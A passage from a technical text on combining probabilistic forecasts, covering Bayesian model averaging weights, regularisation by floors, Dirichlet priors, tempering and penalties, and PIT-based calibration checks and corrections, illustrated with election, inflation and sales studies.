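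Posterior model probabilities can also favor one model by chance, and a longer record doesn't fix this if the models are equally good. For example, 20 equally good models might have quarterly log scores that vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for the difference between any two. After 20 quarters, the luckiest model typically has about six times the weight of an average one. After 100 quarters, it has about 50 times the weight, because the random differences in total log score keep growing and there is no real difference to outweigh them.

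Diebold, Shin and Zhang (2020), in *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments*, simulated the survey problem with 20 forecasters and a record of 20 periods. When all the forecasters were equally good, the best weights were equal. But maximising the past log score gave weight to only about five forecasters on average, and the resulting combination scored −1.31 on the next outcome, worse than the −1.15 from equal weights.

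Such weights can be unstable in forecasts of real elections. *Improving Predictions Using Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging* (Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward, 2012) applied ensemble BMA to six well-known models of the US presidential vote. It fitted the weights for 2004 to the 13 elections from 1952 to 2000, and added the 2004 result to get the weights for 2008. Errors are in percentage points of the two-party vote, and the past error is the root mean squared error over the 13 elections.

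| Model | Past error | Weight for 2004 | Error in 2004 | Weight for 2008 | Error in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | 1.71 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| Abramowitz | 1.50 | 0.00 | 2.2 | 0.06 | −2.4 |
| Hibbs | 1.95 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.4 |
| Fair | 2.07 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.00 | −2.0 |
| Lewis-Beck and Tien | 1.67 | 0.00 | −0.4 | 0.17 | −2.6 |
| Erikson and Wlezien | 2.67 | 0.00 | 4.8 | 0.17 | −0.1 |

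Fair's model had almost half the weight in 2004, missed by 4.8 points, and had no weight in 2008. Abramowitz's model had the smallest past error but no weight in 2004. Montgomery and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since its fitted values had correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 with those of two other models. Redundancy is a legitimate reason for a low weight, but 13 elections are too few to tell which of several nearly identical models to keep. The same elections were also used to estimate the models, so a model that overfitted them would look more accurate than it was.

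The damage was limited because the six forecasts were usually close together. The combination's errors were 2.1 points in 2004 and −0.5 in 2008, compared with 2.2 and −0.4 under equal weights. Over the nine elections from 1976 to 2008, the combination had a root mean squared error of 1.72 points, compared with 2.27 for the best single models.

### A minimum weight for every model

In *Calibrating ensemble forecasting models with sparse data in the social sciences*, Montgomery, Hollenbach and Ward (2015) conclude that standard ensemble BMA works well with many observations, few models and little missing data, but can otherwise misweight the models. They address this with the minimum-weight constant c, which they call the "wisdom of the crowds" parameter.

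A floor of this kind needs only a small change to the E step. Let s be the total weight to reserve, shared equally among K models. After calculating the probability rₖₜ that model k was best on occasion t, the forecaster replaces it with

r*ₖₜ = (1 − s) rₖₜ + s/K.

The M step averages these as before, so no weight can fall below s/K. Setting s to 0 gives standard ensemble BMA, and setting it to 1 gives equal weights.

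In the example with three inflation figures, an s of 0.2 guarantees each model a weight of at least 0.1. The fitted weight of B is 0.39 with the original outcomes and 0.52 with the altered one, compared with 0 and 1 without the adjustment. The weights end up far from the floor because the algorithm applies the adjustment in every iteration, and the densities of A and B are too similar to counteract it much. Imposing the floor only once, after fitting, would give B weights of 0.1 and 0.9, which is nearly as unstable as before.

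The setting c could mean either the floor for each model, so that s = Kc, or the total share, so that s = c. Confusing these two conventions can greatly change the weights. With 20 models, a c of 0.05 means exactly equal weights under the first and a floor of 0.0025 under the second. *Calibrate an ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging model*, a help page for the group's R package EBMAforecast, describes the setting as the "minimum model weight for all models", which suggests the first convention, and gives its default as zero. A user can check by setting c to 0.1 and combining two models, one of which forecasts very poorly. That model should get a weight of 0.10 under the first convention and 0.05 under the second.

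Montgomery and colleagues report that the constant made ensemble BMA more accurate for the 2012 US presidential election and for the US unemployment rate. A single election is weak evidence, so the unemployment series is the more useful test. In *Limitations of Ensemble Bayesian Model Averaging for forecasting social science problems*, Graefe, Küchenhoff and colleagues (2015) found that a simple average had usually beaten standard ensemble BMA in earlier economic studies, so improving on it may be only a modest achievement.

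A floor does harm when a model is bad. The 2012 study also forecast insurgencies in 29 countries, using 696 monthly observations to weight three models. One of them, a deliberately crude regression that classified cases no better than always predicting peace, got a weight of 0.00. With 696 observations, that weight is probably right, and a floor would have raised it.

### Imaginary past observations

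A *Dirichlet prior* is a probability distribution over sets of weights that are positive and add up to one. In its symmetric form, with the same parameter α for every model, its density is proportional to

w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × w_K^(α−1).

The prior mean of each weight is 1/K, and a larger α keeps the weights closer to it. With six models, each weight has a prior mean of 0.17 and a prior standard deviation of 0.14 when α is 1 or 0.05 when α is 10.

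Combining this prior with the likelihood and looking for the most probable weights changes the M step to

wₖ = (Σₜ rₖₜ + α − 1) / (n + K(α − 1)).

The prior adds to the n real occasions α − 1 imaginary ones for each model, on which that model was best. If α is 2 and there are six models, the forecaster behaves as though six more elections had taken place and each model had been best in one of them.

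The minimum weight turns out to be the same thing in another form. Averaging the modified probabilities r*ₖₜ gives exactly this formula if

s = K(α − 1) / [n + K(α − 1)].

The match is exact only if the algorithm keeps updating σ from the original probabilities. In the example with three inflation figures, reserving 20% of the weight has the same effect as adding three-quarters of one imaginary observation, split between the two models. This small amount of prior information moves B's weight from 0 to 0.39, which shows that the three real observations contained little information about the weights.

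With six models and an α of 2, the Dirichlet prior reserves a 32% share after 13 elections but under 1% after 696 observations. A fixed s reserves the same share however long the record is. The Dirichlet prior is therefore the better choice when lack of data is the only reason for spreading the weight. A fixed s makes more sense for a forecaster who expects the ranking of the models to change.

EBMAforecast offers the Dirichlet prior only for normally distributed outcomes and only with Gibbs sampling, a simulation method that draws many sets of weights from their posterior. The default α of 1 leaves the most probable weights unchanged, but the program reports the posterior mean or median, and the prior does shift the mean. If the forecaster knew which of six models had been best in each of 13 elections, a model that had never been best would have a posterior mean weight of 1/19, or about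 0.05. The user can also favour particular models by entering a different α for each one.

### Tempering the marginal likelihood

Standard BMA has no mixture weights to put a prior on, but a forecaster can reduce the influence of the record with the tempering exponent η:

wᵢ ∝ P(Mᵢ) × p(y | Mᵢ)^η.

The tempered weights are the posterior model probabilities when η is 1 and the prior model probabilities, which need not be equal, when η is 0. Between these values, tempering multiplies every difference in log marginal likelihood by η, so an η of 0.5 counts each observation as half an observation.

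The three-model example had forecasts of 2%, 3% and 5% and log marginal likelihoods of −140, −142 and −145. Halving the differences from the highest log marginal likelihood gives 0, −1 and −2.5. Their exponentials are 1, 0.368 and 0.082, and dividing each by their sum, 1.450, gives the second row of the table.

| η | Weight, 2% model | Weight, 3% model | Weight, 5% model | Combined mean | Standard deviation | Chance of inflation above 5% |
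|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 2.14% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 2.42% | 1.26 | 3.5% |
| 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 2.77% | 1.44 | 8.4% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.33% | 1.60 | 17.5% |

Each model's own standard deviation is 1 point throughout, so the intervals widen only because the models disagree. A forecaster who tempers the weights only because the ranking seems due to luck will also report wider intervals and a much higher risk of high inflation. This improves the forecast if the original intervals were too narrow, but makes it worse if they were already right.

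Tempering gives very unlikely models less weight than a floor does. To bring the weight of the 2% model down to 0.69 with a floor, the forecaster would have to reserve 34% of the total weight and split it equally among the models. The 5% model would then get 0.12, compared with 0.06 under tempering, and the combined standard deviation would be 1.40 instead of 1.26. The floor gives every model the same minimum, however bad its record. Tempering still takes the models' relative records into account, so it suits a list that may include some very poor ones.

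A fixed η slows the concentration of weight but doesn't prevent it. If the 2% model keeps beating the 3% model by 0.02 per quarter, the odds between them after 500 quarters are 22,000 to 1 without tempering and about 150 to 1 with an η of 0.5. The tempered odds reach 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 quarters. The weight stays spread permanently only if η falls as the record grows.

Wright's adjustment for overlapping forecasts, described earlier, is equivalent to tempering with η = 1/h when the models are the same size. The overlap justifies that exponent, but when observations don't overlap, η is a setting to tune.

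### Penalties on uneven weights

Diebold and colleagues reach similar weights from a different starting point. They choose the weights that minimise

−Σₜ log [Σₖ wₖ gₖ(yₜ)] + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and the weights must be non-negative and add up to one. The first term is the past log score with its sign reversed, the same quantity that ensemble BMA works with. The *ridge* penalty is Σ(wₖ − 1/K)², the squared distance from equal weights. The *entropy* penalty is −Σ log wₖ, which becomes infinite as any weight approaches zero, so it keeps every forecaster in the combination. They prove that the entropy penalty gives the most probable weights under a Dirichlet prior with α = 1 + λ. It is therefore another version of the imaginary observations.

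The simulation has two versions, one with 20 equally good forecasters and one in which half of them receive much noisier information. The table gives the average log score for the next outcome and, in brackets, the average number of forecasters kept.

| Weights | All equally good | Half much noisier |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −1.31 (5.3) | −1.29 (4.7) |
| Ridge penalty | −1.15 (20) | −1.19 (8.7) |
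| Entropy penalty | −1.15 (20) | −1.27 (20) |
| Simple average of the ten that did best together | −1.18 (10) | −1.18 (10) |
| Equal weights | −1.15 (20) | −1.64 (20) |

The penalties help in both cases, but the size of the improvement and the best penalty strength differ greatly. The best entropy λ was 5.22 when all the forecasters were equally good, which adds about 104 imaginary observations to the 20 real ones. With noisy forecasters in the pool, it was 0.05, which adds one imaginary observation in total. These values were chosen in hindsight, so the scores are upper limits on what a forecaster could achieve in practice. The simple average of ten comes close to the best score in both columns without any λ, but ten is also the number of good forecasters in the second column.

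On real data the penalties made little difference. Diebold and colleagues combined one-year-ahead forecasts of eurozone inflation from 18 participants in the European Central Bank's survey, re-estimating the weights each quarter from a 20-quarter window. Over 75 quarters from 2001 to 2019, the log score was −1.88 with no penalty, −1.86 with ridge and −1.87 with entropy, again with λ chosen in hindsight. Equal weights scored −1.98 and the best individual forecaster −2.02. The unpenalised combination gave weight to only 3.5 forecasters on average but assigned the outcomes densities about 10% higher than equal weights did, so uneven weights are not always the result of luck.

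Part of that advantage may come from an artificial 19th forecaster that always gave the same flat distribution. The fitted combinations could put weight on it, but the simple average did not include it. After 2007 the survey's average forecast was too narrow, and the fitted combinations moved probability into both tails. The more concentrated weights therefore produced the wider forecast, the reverse of the three-model example. Whether spreading weight widens or narrows the forecast depends on which models gain weight.

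### Shrinking towards past accuracy

Equal weights are not the only sensible target. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose a regularised linear pool for point forecasts that shrinks towards weights based on past accuracy. In its simplest version, the weights minimise

Σ wᵢ²(fᵢ − f̄)² + λ Σ (wᵢ − vᵢ)²,

where fᵢ is forecaster i's current forecast, f̄ is the average of the current forecasts and vᵢ is the weight suggested by the forecaster's record. The first term reduces the weight of anyone far from the current consensus. Applied to forecasts of 2%, 3% and 5% with λ at zero, it would give weights of 0.06, 0.91 and 0.04, because 3% is closest to the average. The penalty stops the method from simply following the crowd. In a version with an entropy penalty, it again corresponds to a Dirichlet prior,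 but one that hands out the imaginary observations according to past accuracy.

Su and colleagues tested an average of six versions on the M5 competition, in which teams forecast Walmart's daily sales. For 154 aggregated sales series, they used 21 days of past forecasts to set the weights and the following seven days to test them. The errors below are root mean squared errors divided by those of a no-change forecast.

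| Method | 5 teams | 15 teams | 20 teams | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised pool | 0.340 | 0.335 | 0.339 | 0.345 |
| Weights from past errors, with one common correlation | 0.351 | 0.343 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| Equal weights | 0.348 | 0.351 | 0.354 | 0.368 |
| Regression of outcomes on forecasts | 0.430 | 0.935 | 2.314 | 0.788 |

The regression's weights may be negative and need not add up to one. With 20 teams and 21 days, it had almost as many weights to estimate as outcomes, and its error was more than six times that of equal weights. Requiring the weights to be positive and add up to one prevents most of this extra error. The regularised pool's gain over equal weights was smaller, at 2% to 6%. The test covers a single week. Su and colleagues picked the teams by their final ranking in the competition, which included that week, so every method in the table looks better than it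 should.

The second test used the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 2000 to mid-2025, with forecasts of GDP growth, the change in unemployment and consumer price inflation for the current and the next quarter. The regularised pool had the smallest error in five of the six comparisons. In those five, its error was lower than the next best method's by between 0.1%, for next-quarter inflation, and 6%, for current-quarter GDP growth. The regression had a smaller error for next-quarter unemployment, 2.52 against the pool's 2.57, but its error for current-quarter unemployment was more than four times the pool's.

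### Choosing the setting

Forecasters usually choose s, α, η or λ by held-out score, much as Wright suggested for φ. They keep the value that would have given the best past forecasts, with the weights at each date computed from earlier data only. Su and colleagues did this for every quarter of the survey data, using the previous 16 quarters. They used an eight-quarter window to compute the past-accuracy weights and the remaining eight quarters to score the values of λ.

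A record too short to estimate the weights is usually also too short to choose the setting that controls them, such as a ridge penalty. Eight quarterly scores can rule out a disastrous setting but can't distinguish between reasonable ones. In the eurozone data, the best ridge penalty improved the log score by 0.02 per quarter over no penalty. If the quarterly difference between two settings has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over eight quarters has a standard error of 0.035, which is larger than the gain. Reducing the standard error to half the gain would take 100 quarters, or 25 years. One-year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so they would need an even longer record.

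A forecaster can avoid depending on that choice by averaging over several settings. Su and colleagues averaged their six versions, and got similar results when they picked the best one by its validation score. A forecaster can also fix a moderate setting in advance and check that halving or doubling it doesn't change the forecast much. Diebold and colleagues suggest always using the simple average of the four forecasters that did best together. In the eurozone data, this average scored −1.87, the same as the entropy penalty at its best λ.

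Averaging four forecasters can be enough because forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, study how the gains from averaging more forecasters shrink, partly with a model in which all errors are equally correlated. If each error has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of an average of K forecasts has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/K. With ρ at 0.5, that is 0.625 for four forecasters and 0.525 for 20, so averaging four gives almost 80% of the reduction from averaging 20.

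## Checking and correcting the calibration of the combined forecast

Even with good weights, a combined forecast can have intervals that are too narrow or too wide. Its 90% intervals may contain 80% of outcomes, or 97%, and the forecaster can check this only by comparing past forecasts with what happened.

### Reading the PIT histogram

The check begins with a set of forecasts that use only data available at the time, including for the weights and for settings such as φ. For each one, the forecaster records the PIT, the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If Fₖ(y) is the probability that model k gives to values up to y, the PIT of a linear pool is

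w₁F₁(y) + … + w_K F_K(y),

which is the weighted average of the models' own PITs.

The next step is to draw a histogram of the PITs, which should be flat. Suppose the outcomes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the PITs that four forecasts would produce in a very long record.

| Forecast | PITs below 0.1 | PITs from 0.4 to 0.6 | PITs above 0.9 | Shape | Coverage of 90% intervals |
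|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat | 90% |
| Standard deviation of 0.8 (overconfident) | 15% | 16% | 15% | U | 81% |
| Standard deviation of 1.25 (underconfident) | 5% | 25% | 5% | Hump | 96% |
| Mean of 0.5 (too high) | 22% | 18% | 4% | Downward slope | 86% |

Short records give uneven histograms even when the forecasts are calibrated. Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, use five bins and compare each bin's share with the range 20% ± 1.96√(0.2 × 0.8/n), where n is the number of forecasts. With 100 forecasts, the range is 12% to 28%. The coverage of 90% intervals has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/n), which is 3 percentage points with 100 forecasts and 4.7 with 40. The overconfident forecast in the table is 9 points short of its stated coverage, but with only 40 forecasts this is less than two standard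 errors.

A flat histogram can also hide errors that cancel out. Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, simulated a pool that was too narrow in some periods and too wide in others, and its histogram over the whole sample was close to flat. Forecasters should also plot the PITs in time order, or draw separate histograms for different parts of the record.

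### Formal tests

Two common tests check whether the PITs are uniform. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the observed and expected shares of PITs below any value. With 100 independent PITs, a gap of more than about 0.13 is significant at the 5% level. The Anderson–Darling test gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1, so it is better at detecting errors in the tails. Rossi and Sekhposyan applied both tests to one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts from 31 regressions. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected uniformity for none of them, while the Anderson–Darling test rejected it for all 31.

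Other tests first convert each PIT to the corresponding value of a standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.98 becomes 2.05. If the forecasts are calibrated, the converted values follow that bell curve. Berkowitz's test checks whether they have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation from one period to the next. The Doornik–Hansen test checks their skewness and the thickness of their tails, which Berkowitz's test does not cover.

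The PITs of one-step-ahead forecasts should also be independent over time. A run of high PITs means that the forecaster kept underestimating the outcome. The Ljung–Box test combines the squared correlations between PITs one, two, three and four periods apart. With 100 PITs and correlation only between consecutive PITs, the test rejects independence when that correlation exceeds about 0.3. Applying the same test to the squared deviations of the PITs from their mean can reveal calm and turbulent periods that the forecasts missed. Rossi and Sekhposyan also used Donald Andrews's test to look for a change in the average PIT, or the average squared PIT, at an unknown date.

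Running many tests produces false alarms. If ten tests at the 5% level were independent, a calibrated forecast would fail at least one of them 40% of the time. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but one failure in ten is still weak evidence of a problem.

#### Overlapping forecasts

Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so one surprise affects several consecutive PITs. This makes the PITs correlated even when the forecasts are perfect, and tests that assume independence reject too often. The usual standard error of the coverage is also too small.

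The usual remedy is to split the forecasts into four groups, each with one forecast per year, and test each group separately. Because running four tests raises the chance of a false alarm, the forecaster applies the Bonferroni correction and rejects calibration at the 5% level only if one of the p-values is below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. This procedure reduces power. With 25 years of data, each group has only 25 forecasts, and the standard error of the coverage of 90% intervals is 6 percentage points.

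### When weight collapses onto one model

A combined forecast can be too narrow or too wide, for different reasons. It becomes too narrow when nearly all the weight goes to one model without good reason. If two models have weights w and 1 − w, the between-model variance is w(1 − w) times the squared difference between their means, so it approaches zero as w approaches 1.

In the earlier example, models A and B forecast inflation of 2% and 3%, and weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gave a combined standard deviation of 0.66 points. Suppose those weights are correct. A forecaster who gives A a weight of 0.99 would report a standard deviation of only 0.51 points. If the forecaster uses A alone, the 90% interval contains the outcome 90% of the time when A is true but only 36% of the time when B is true, so its overall coverage is 77%.

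With a long record, the weights can collapse onto a single model even when every candidate is wrong, and the PIT histogram will then tend towards a U shape.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts makes them too wide

The opposite error occurs when the individual forecasts are already calibrated. Hora proved in 2004 that averaging two different calibrated density forecasts always gives an uncalibrated one. Ranjan and Gneiting found a similar problem in 2010 for forecasts of binary events. In *Combining Predictive Distributions*, Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) brought these results together and showed that linear pooling tends to make forecasts more spread out. They call a forecast overdispersed if the variance of its PIT is below 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution.

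The proof is short because the pool's PIT is the weighted average of the components' PITs. If every component is calibrated, each of their PITs is uniform, with a variance of 1/12. Write ρⱼₖ for the correlation between the PITs of components j and k. Then the variance of the pool's PIT is

(1/12) Σⱼ Σₖ wⱼ wₖ ρⱼₖ.

The weights add up to one and no correlation exceeds 1, so the double sum is at most 1. It equals 1 only if the PITs of all the components with positive weight are perfectly correlated, which for uniform variables means they are identical. Otherwise the variance of the pool's PITs is below 1/12, so they bunch around the middle and their histogram has a hump. The argument doesn't depend on how the forecaster chose the weights, so it applies to BMA, stacking and equal weighting.

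#### Two forecasters with different information

Suppose inflation next year will be 2 + D + C + E percent, where D is the effect of demand, C is the effect of energy costs and E is everything else. The three effects are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. One forecaster knows only D and forecasts a bell curve with mean 2 + D and variance 2. The other knows only C and forecasts a bell curve with mean 2 + C and variance 2. Both forecasts are calibrated because each variance correctly allows for the two effects the forecaster doesn't know.

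An equal-weight pool has mean 2 + (D + C)/2 and variance 2 + (D − C)²/4, which averages 2.5. Its forecast error is (D + C)/2 + E, which has a variance of only 1.5. The forecasters' disagreement increases the pool's variance, but they disagree because each knows something the other doesn't, and averaging their forecasts reduces the error.

The two forecasters' PITs have a correlation of 0.48, so the variance of the pool's PIT is (1 + 0.48)/2 × 1/12, or 0.062, compared with 0.083 for a calibrated forecast. The pool's 90% intervals contain about 96% of outcomes.

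The pool still does better than either forecaster, with an expected log score of −1.69 compared with −1.77 for each of them. A pool's log score is always at least the weighted average of its components' scores, because the logarithm of a weighted average is never less than the weighted average of the logarithms. A forecaster who knew both D and C would score −1.42. Whoever combines the forecasts should therefore keep the pool and correct its spread.

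#### How this fits with the calibration of BMA

This theorem is consistent with the earlier result that BMA intervals are calibrated when the true model is among the candidates and the priors are right, because the two results make different assumptions about the components. In the example with models A and B, A alone is overconfident, and the between-model variance adds the uncertainty missing from its forecast. In the example with D and C, both forecasts already include all the uncertainty they should, so the between-model variance makes the combined forecast too wide.

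In practice, component forecasts are seldom calibrated. If they are too narrow, pooling widens the forecast and may bring it close to calibration, which Gneiting and Ranjan suggest partly explains why linear pools succeed. The forecaster still has to check whether a particular combination is too wide or too narrow.

### Output growth and inflation in the United States

Rossi and Sekhposyan ran such checks on forecasts of US output growth and inflation, using data from 1959 to 2010. Each of their basic regressions used past values of the target and one other predictor, such as an interest rate, a stock index or a measure of money. They re-estimated every model each quarter on the most recent 40 quarters of data and forecast one quarter and one year ahead.

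They combined the regressions in three ways. The first was an equal average. The second, BMA with least-squares coefficients, changed only the weights. The third, full BMA, also shrank the coefficients, with φ at 1. Another version of BMA averaged over models with any number of predictors, using Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for the probable models. For comparison, they included an autoregression, a large Bayesian vector autoregression, and a factor model, which condenses all the predictors into two or three series.

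The table shows how many of ten checks each method passed at the 5% level. The checks are the two tests of uniformity, two tests each for serial correlation and stability, three versions of Berkowitz's test, and the Doornik–Hansen test. For the one-year forecasts, Rossi and Sekhposyan split the sample into four groups and applied the Bonferroni correction.

| Method | Output growth, one quarter | Inflation, one quarter | Output growth, one year | Inflation, one year |
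|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Full BMA | 7 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| BMA, least-squares coefficients | 7 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| BMA, any number of predictors | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Autoregression | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| Factor model | 8 | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Vector autoregression | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Rossi and Sekhposyan single out full BMA for inflation one quarter ahead and the equal average for output growth one year ahead. The inflation result is more impressive because full BMA was the only method to pass every check, even though all 31 of the regressions it combined failed the Anderson–Darling test. For output growth one year ahead, three other methods also passed all ten checks. The equal average passed two of the checks only because of the Bonferroni correction, with p-values of 0.02, while the factor model's lowest p-value was 0.05.

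Full BMA and the least-squares version estimate the coefficients differently, and their results for inflation differed greatly. The least-squares version failed three checks one quarter ahead and four one year ahead. This suggests that BMA's success with inflation came at least partly from shrinking the coefficients, not just from the weights.

Full BMA's one-quarter forecasts of output growth failed the Anderson–Darling test and two versions of Berkowitz's test. Its one-year forecasts of output growth were unstable over time, and its one-year forecasts of inflation failed the Doornik–Hansen test.

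The version that allowed any number of predictors did much worse, failing all ten checks for both variables one quarter ahead. Its forecast distributions were too wide, since too many outcomes fell in the middle of them. The prior may be one reason. With φ at 1, the formula for the error variance counts only half of the fit that least squares achieves. This matters most for models with many predictors, because they fit a 40-quarter sample closely.

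These tests measure calibration, not accuracy. Rossi and Sekhposyan did not compare scores, so a method that passed every test may still have produced wide, uninformative forecasts. Besher and colleagues compared a broader range of probabilistic forecasting methods and found that the best method can differ depending on whether the criterion is calibration, sharpness or accuracy.

### Intervals in ecology

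Dormann, Calabrese and colleagues (2018) are more pessimistic in their review, *Model averaging in ecology*. They conclude that intervals for model-averaged predictions "seldom manage to achieve nominal coverage". They illustrate this with a simulation that averages four linear regressions with equal weights and computes 95% intervals in three ways.

The first method estimates how the errors of the four predictions vary together, and calculates the variance of their average. It assumes that the average is unbiased. The second, by Buckland and colleagues, uses the standard deviation

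Σ wₖ √(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²),

where μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of prediction k and μ is the combined mean. The third method mixes the distributions, as a linear pool does. For models A and B, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, Buckland's formula gives 0.64 points and mixing gives 0.66. Mixing can never give the smaller number, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares.

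In the simulation, the first method gave the narrowest intervals and mixing the widest, but all three methods' intervals contained the true value too rarely. Only the full model, a single regression with all the predictors, had accurate coverage. Dormann and colleagues suspect that bias in the averaged predictions was the cause. If so, the simulation doesn't contradict the theorem about linear pools, because the theorem assumes calibrated components and a biased component is not calibrated.

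This simulation is only indirect evidence about BMA, because its weights were equal rather than posterior probabilities, and its intervals were for the true mean rather than for a new observation, which also varies around that mean. The full model is also available only when the candidates are versions of one larger model. Dormann and colleagues recommend measuring the uncertainty of averaged predictions by cross-validation, which tests them on data held out from the fitting. They do not recommend selecting a single model instead, which would understate the error.

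### Rescaling the spread

The simplest correction multiplies the spread of every component by the same factor ν. If mₖ is the median of component k, the *spread-adjusted linear pool* gives values up to y a probability of

Σ wₖ Fₖ(mₖ + (y − mₖ)/ν).

A ν below 1 narrows the components and a ν above 1 widens them. The forecaster chooses the value that gives past forecasts the best score. In the example with demand and energy costs, each component has a variance of 2 and their disagreement adds 0.5 on average. A ν of 0.71 halves the component variance to 1, so the total becomes 1.5, which matches the actual error. Weather forecasters have used this method successfully, and the CRPS adjustment of σ in ensemble BMA works in much the same way.

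Rescaling doesn't change the components' medians, so it can't correct a bias or remove the spread between the components. If two forecasts always have medians of 2% and 8% and inflation always turns out close to 5%, the pool remains too wide however small ν is.

### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a correction that acts on the pool as a whole. The *beta-transformed linear pool* gives values up to y a probability of

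Beta(w₁F₁(y) + … + w_K F_K(y); a, b),

where Beta(p; a, b) is the probability that a beta distribution with parameters a and b gives to values up to p. With a and b both equal to 1, this is the ordinary linear pool. Raising both together narrows the forecast and lowering both widens it. An a larger than b moves the forecast upwards.

The density of the corrected forecast is the pool's density multiplied by the beta density at the pool's PIT. The corrected log score is therefore

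log score of the pool + log beta density at the PIT.

If the forecaster keeps the BMA weights, only the second term depends on a and b, so choosing them by log score means fitting a beta distribution to the past PITs. The forecaster can also estimate a, b and the weights together. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, describes how to do this by maximum likelihood, while *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016) minimizes the average CRPS. Weights estimated jointly with a and b by either method are no longer posterior model probabilities.

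In the two-forecaster example, the pool's PIT has a variance of 0.062, close to that of a beta distribution with a = b = 1.5. With these values, the corrected 90% interval runs from the point where the pool's cumulative probability is 9.7% to the point where it is 90.3%. The correction assigns 96% probability to the pool's original 90% interval, which matches that interval's actual coverage. The expected log score rises from −1.69 to −1.64.

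*Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) concludes that the transformed pool will be calibrated even when its components are calibrated. The theorem it relies on does not go that far. Gneiting and Ranjan show that the method is "flexibly dispersive", and *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) makes clear that this property concerns the variance of the PITs. Some choice of parameters makes this variance 1/12, the variance of a uniform distribution, but PITs can have that variance without being uniform. When Wu and Griffin simulated PIT histograms with two or three peaks, none of their beta corrections passed any of four tests of uniformity.

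*Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* replaces the single beta distribution with a mixture of several, which can match more complicated PIT histograms. *Forecast combinations* reports that this mixture did substantially better than the linear pool in simulations and empirical examples. But its extra parameters require more data, and a few dozen PITs are hardly enough to determine the shape of a histogram with three peaks.

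For time series, all these corrections assume that the calibration errors will stay the same. They also can't remove serial dependence. If a high PIT this quarter makes a high one likely next quarter, applying a fixed transformation to both won't change that.

### Corrections that change over time

Wu and Griffin let the correction change from one period to the next. After each outcome, their first method shifts a and b in the direction that would have raised the latest log score. The right speed of adjustment is unknown, so they run five versions, from one that never changes a and b to one that changes them quickly, and give more weight to those that have recently done well. In their second method, a small neural network also takes the shape of the current forecast as input, such as its width and skewness, and corrects the forecast before the outcome is known. They try both methods with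 the beta correction and with a spline, which is a more flexible curve.

They also derive a limit on what any such correction can achieve. Suppose the PITs have density π and the correction multiplies the forecast density by t at each PIT. The expected gain in log score is then

E[log t] = E[log π] − E[log(π/t)],

where E is the expectation over the PITs. The last term is never negative, by the same argument that proves BMA's optimality, so the gain can't exceed E[log π]. This maximum is zero if the forecast is already calibrated. A badly estimated correction makes the last term larger than the first and lowers the score.

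Wu and Griffin tested this in seven simulated settings. When the calibration errors were constant, a fixed correction, re-estimated from all past PITs, worked best. The adaptive method without the network scored 0.015 to 0.021 lower per period because it adjusted to noise. This adaptive method beat the fixed correction only in the setting where narrow and wide periods cancelled out, with the beta version gaining 0.091 per period. The network helped most when the pool suddenly became too wide, since it could detect the change from the forecast itself, while the other methods needed several outcomes.

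Adapting the correction to recent PITs can also create serial dependence. In one setting, the uncorrected pool passed the Ljung–Box test in 7.1 of 12 versions on average, while the adaptive beta corrections passed it in none.

Wu and Griffin combined 32 models of monthly exchange rates for nine currencies from 1990 to 2020, with weights based on past log scores. The pool was already close to calibrated for most currencies. The exception was the yen, for which it passed two of six calibration tests before correction and five afterwards. No correction significantly improved the pool's log score.

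For US inflation, the PITs of a pool of four models failed three tests of uniformity, mostly because the pool's inflation forecasts were too high. After any of the corrections, they passed all three, though the Ljung–Box test still rejected independence. The fixed beta correction raised the log score by 0.032 per quarter, which was not significant, while the fixed spline lowered it by 0.045. The spline has 13 parameters, which Wu and Griffin estimated from at most 150 PITs. The adaptive corrections significantly improved the 90% and 95% intervals, as measured by a score that rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses. In a shorter test of 100 quarters, the fixed beta correction lowered the log score by 0.068. Correcting calibration can therefore make forecasts worse, so it is worth testing a correction on later data before adopting it.

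### Conformal prediction with BMA

*Conformal prediction* offers a stronger guarantee, but only for intervals and other sets of values. *CBMA* (Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong, 2025) combines it with BMA. The forecaster adds a possible value of the next outcome to the data as if it had happened, then updates the model weights and parameters. Each observation's score, including the imagined one's, is its density under the updated BMA forecast. The forecaster rejects the possible value if its score is among the lowest tenth. The values that are not rejected form the 90% prediction set.

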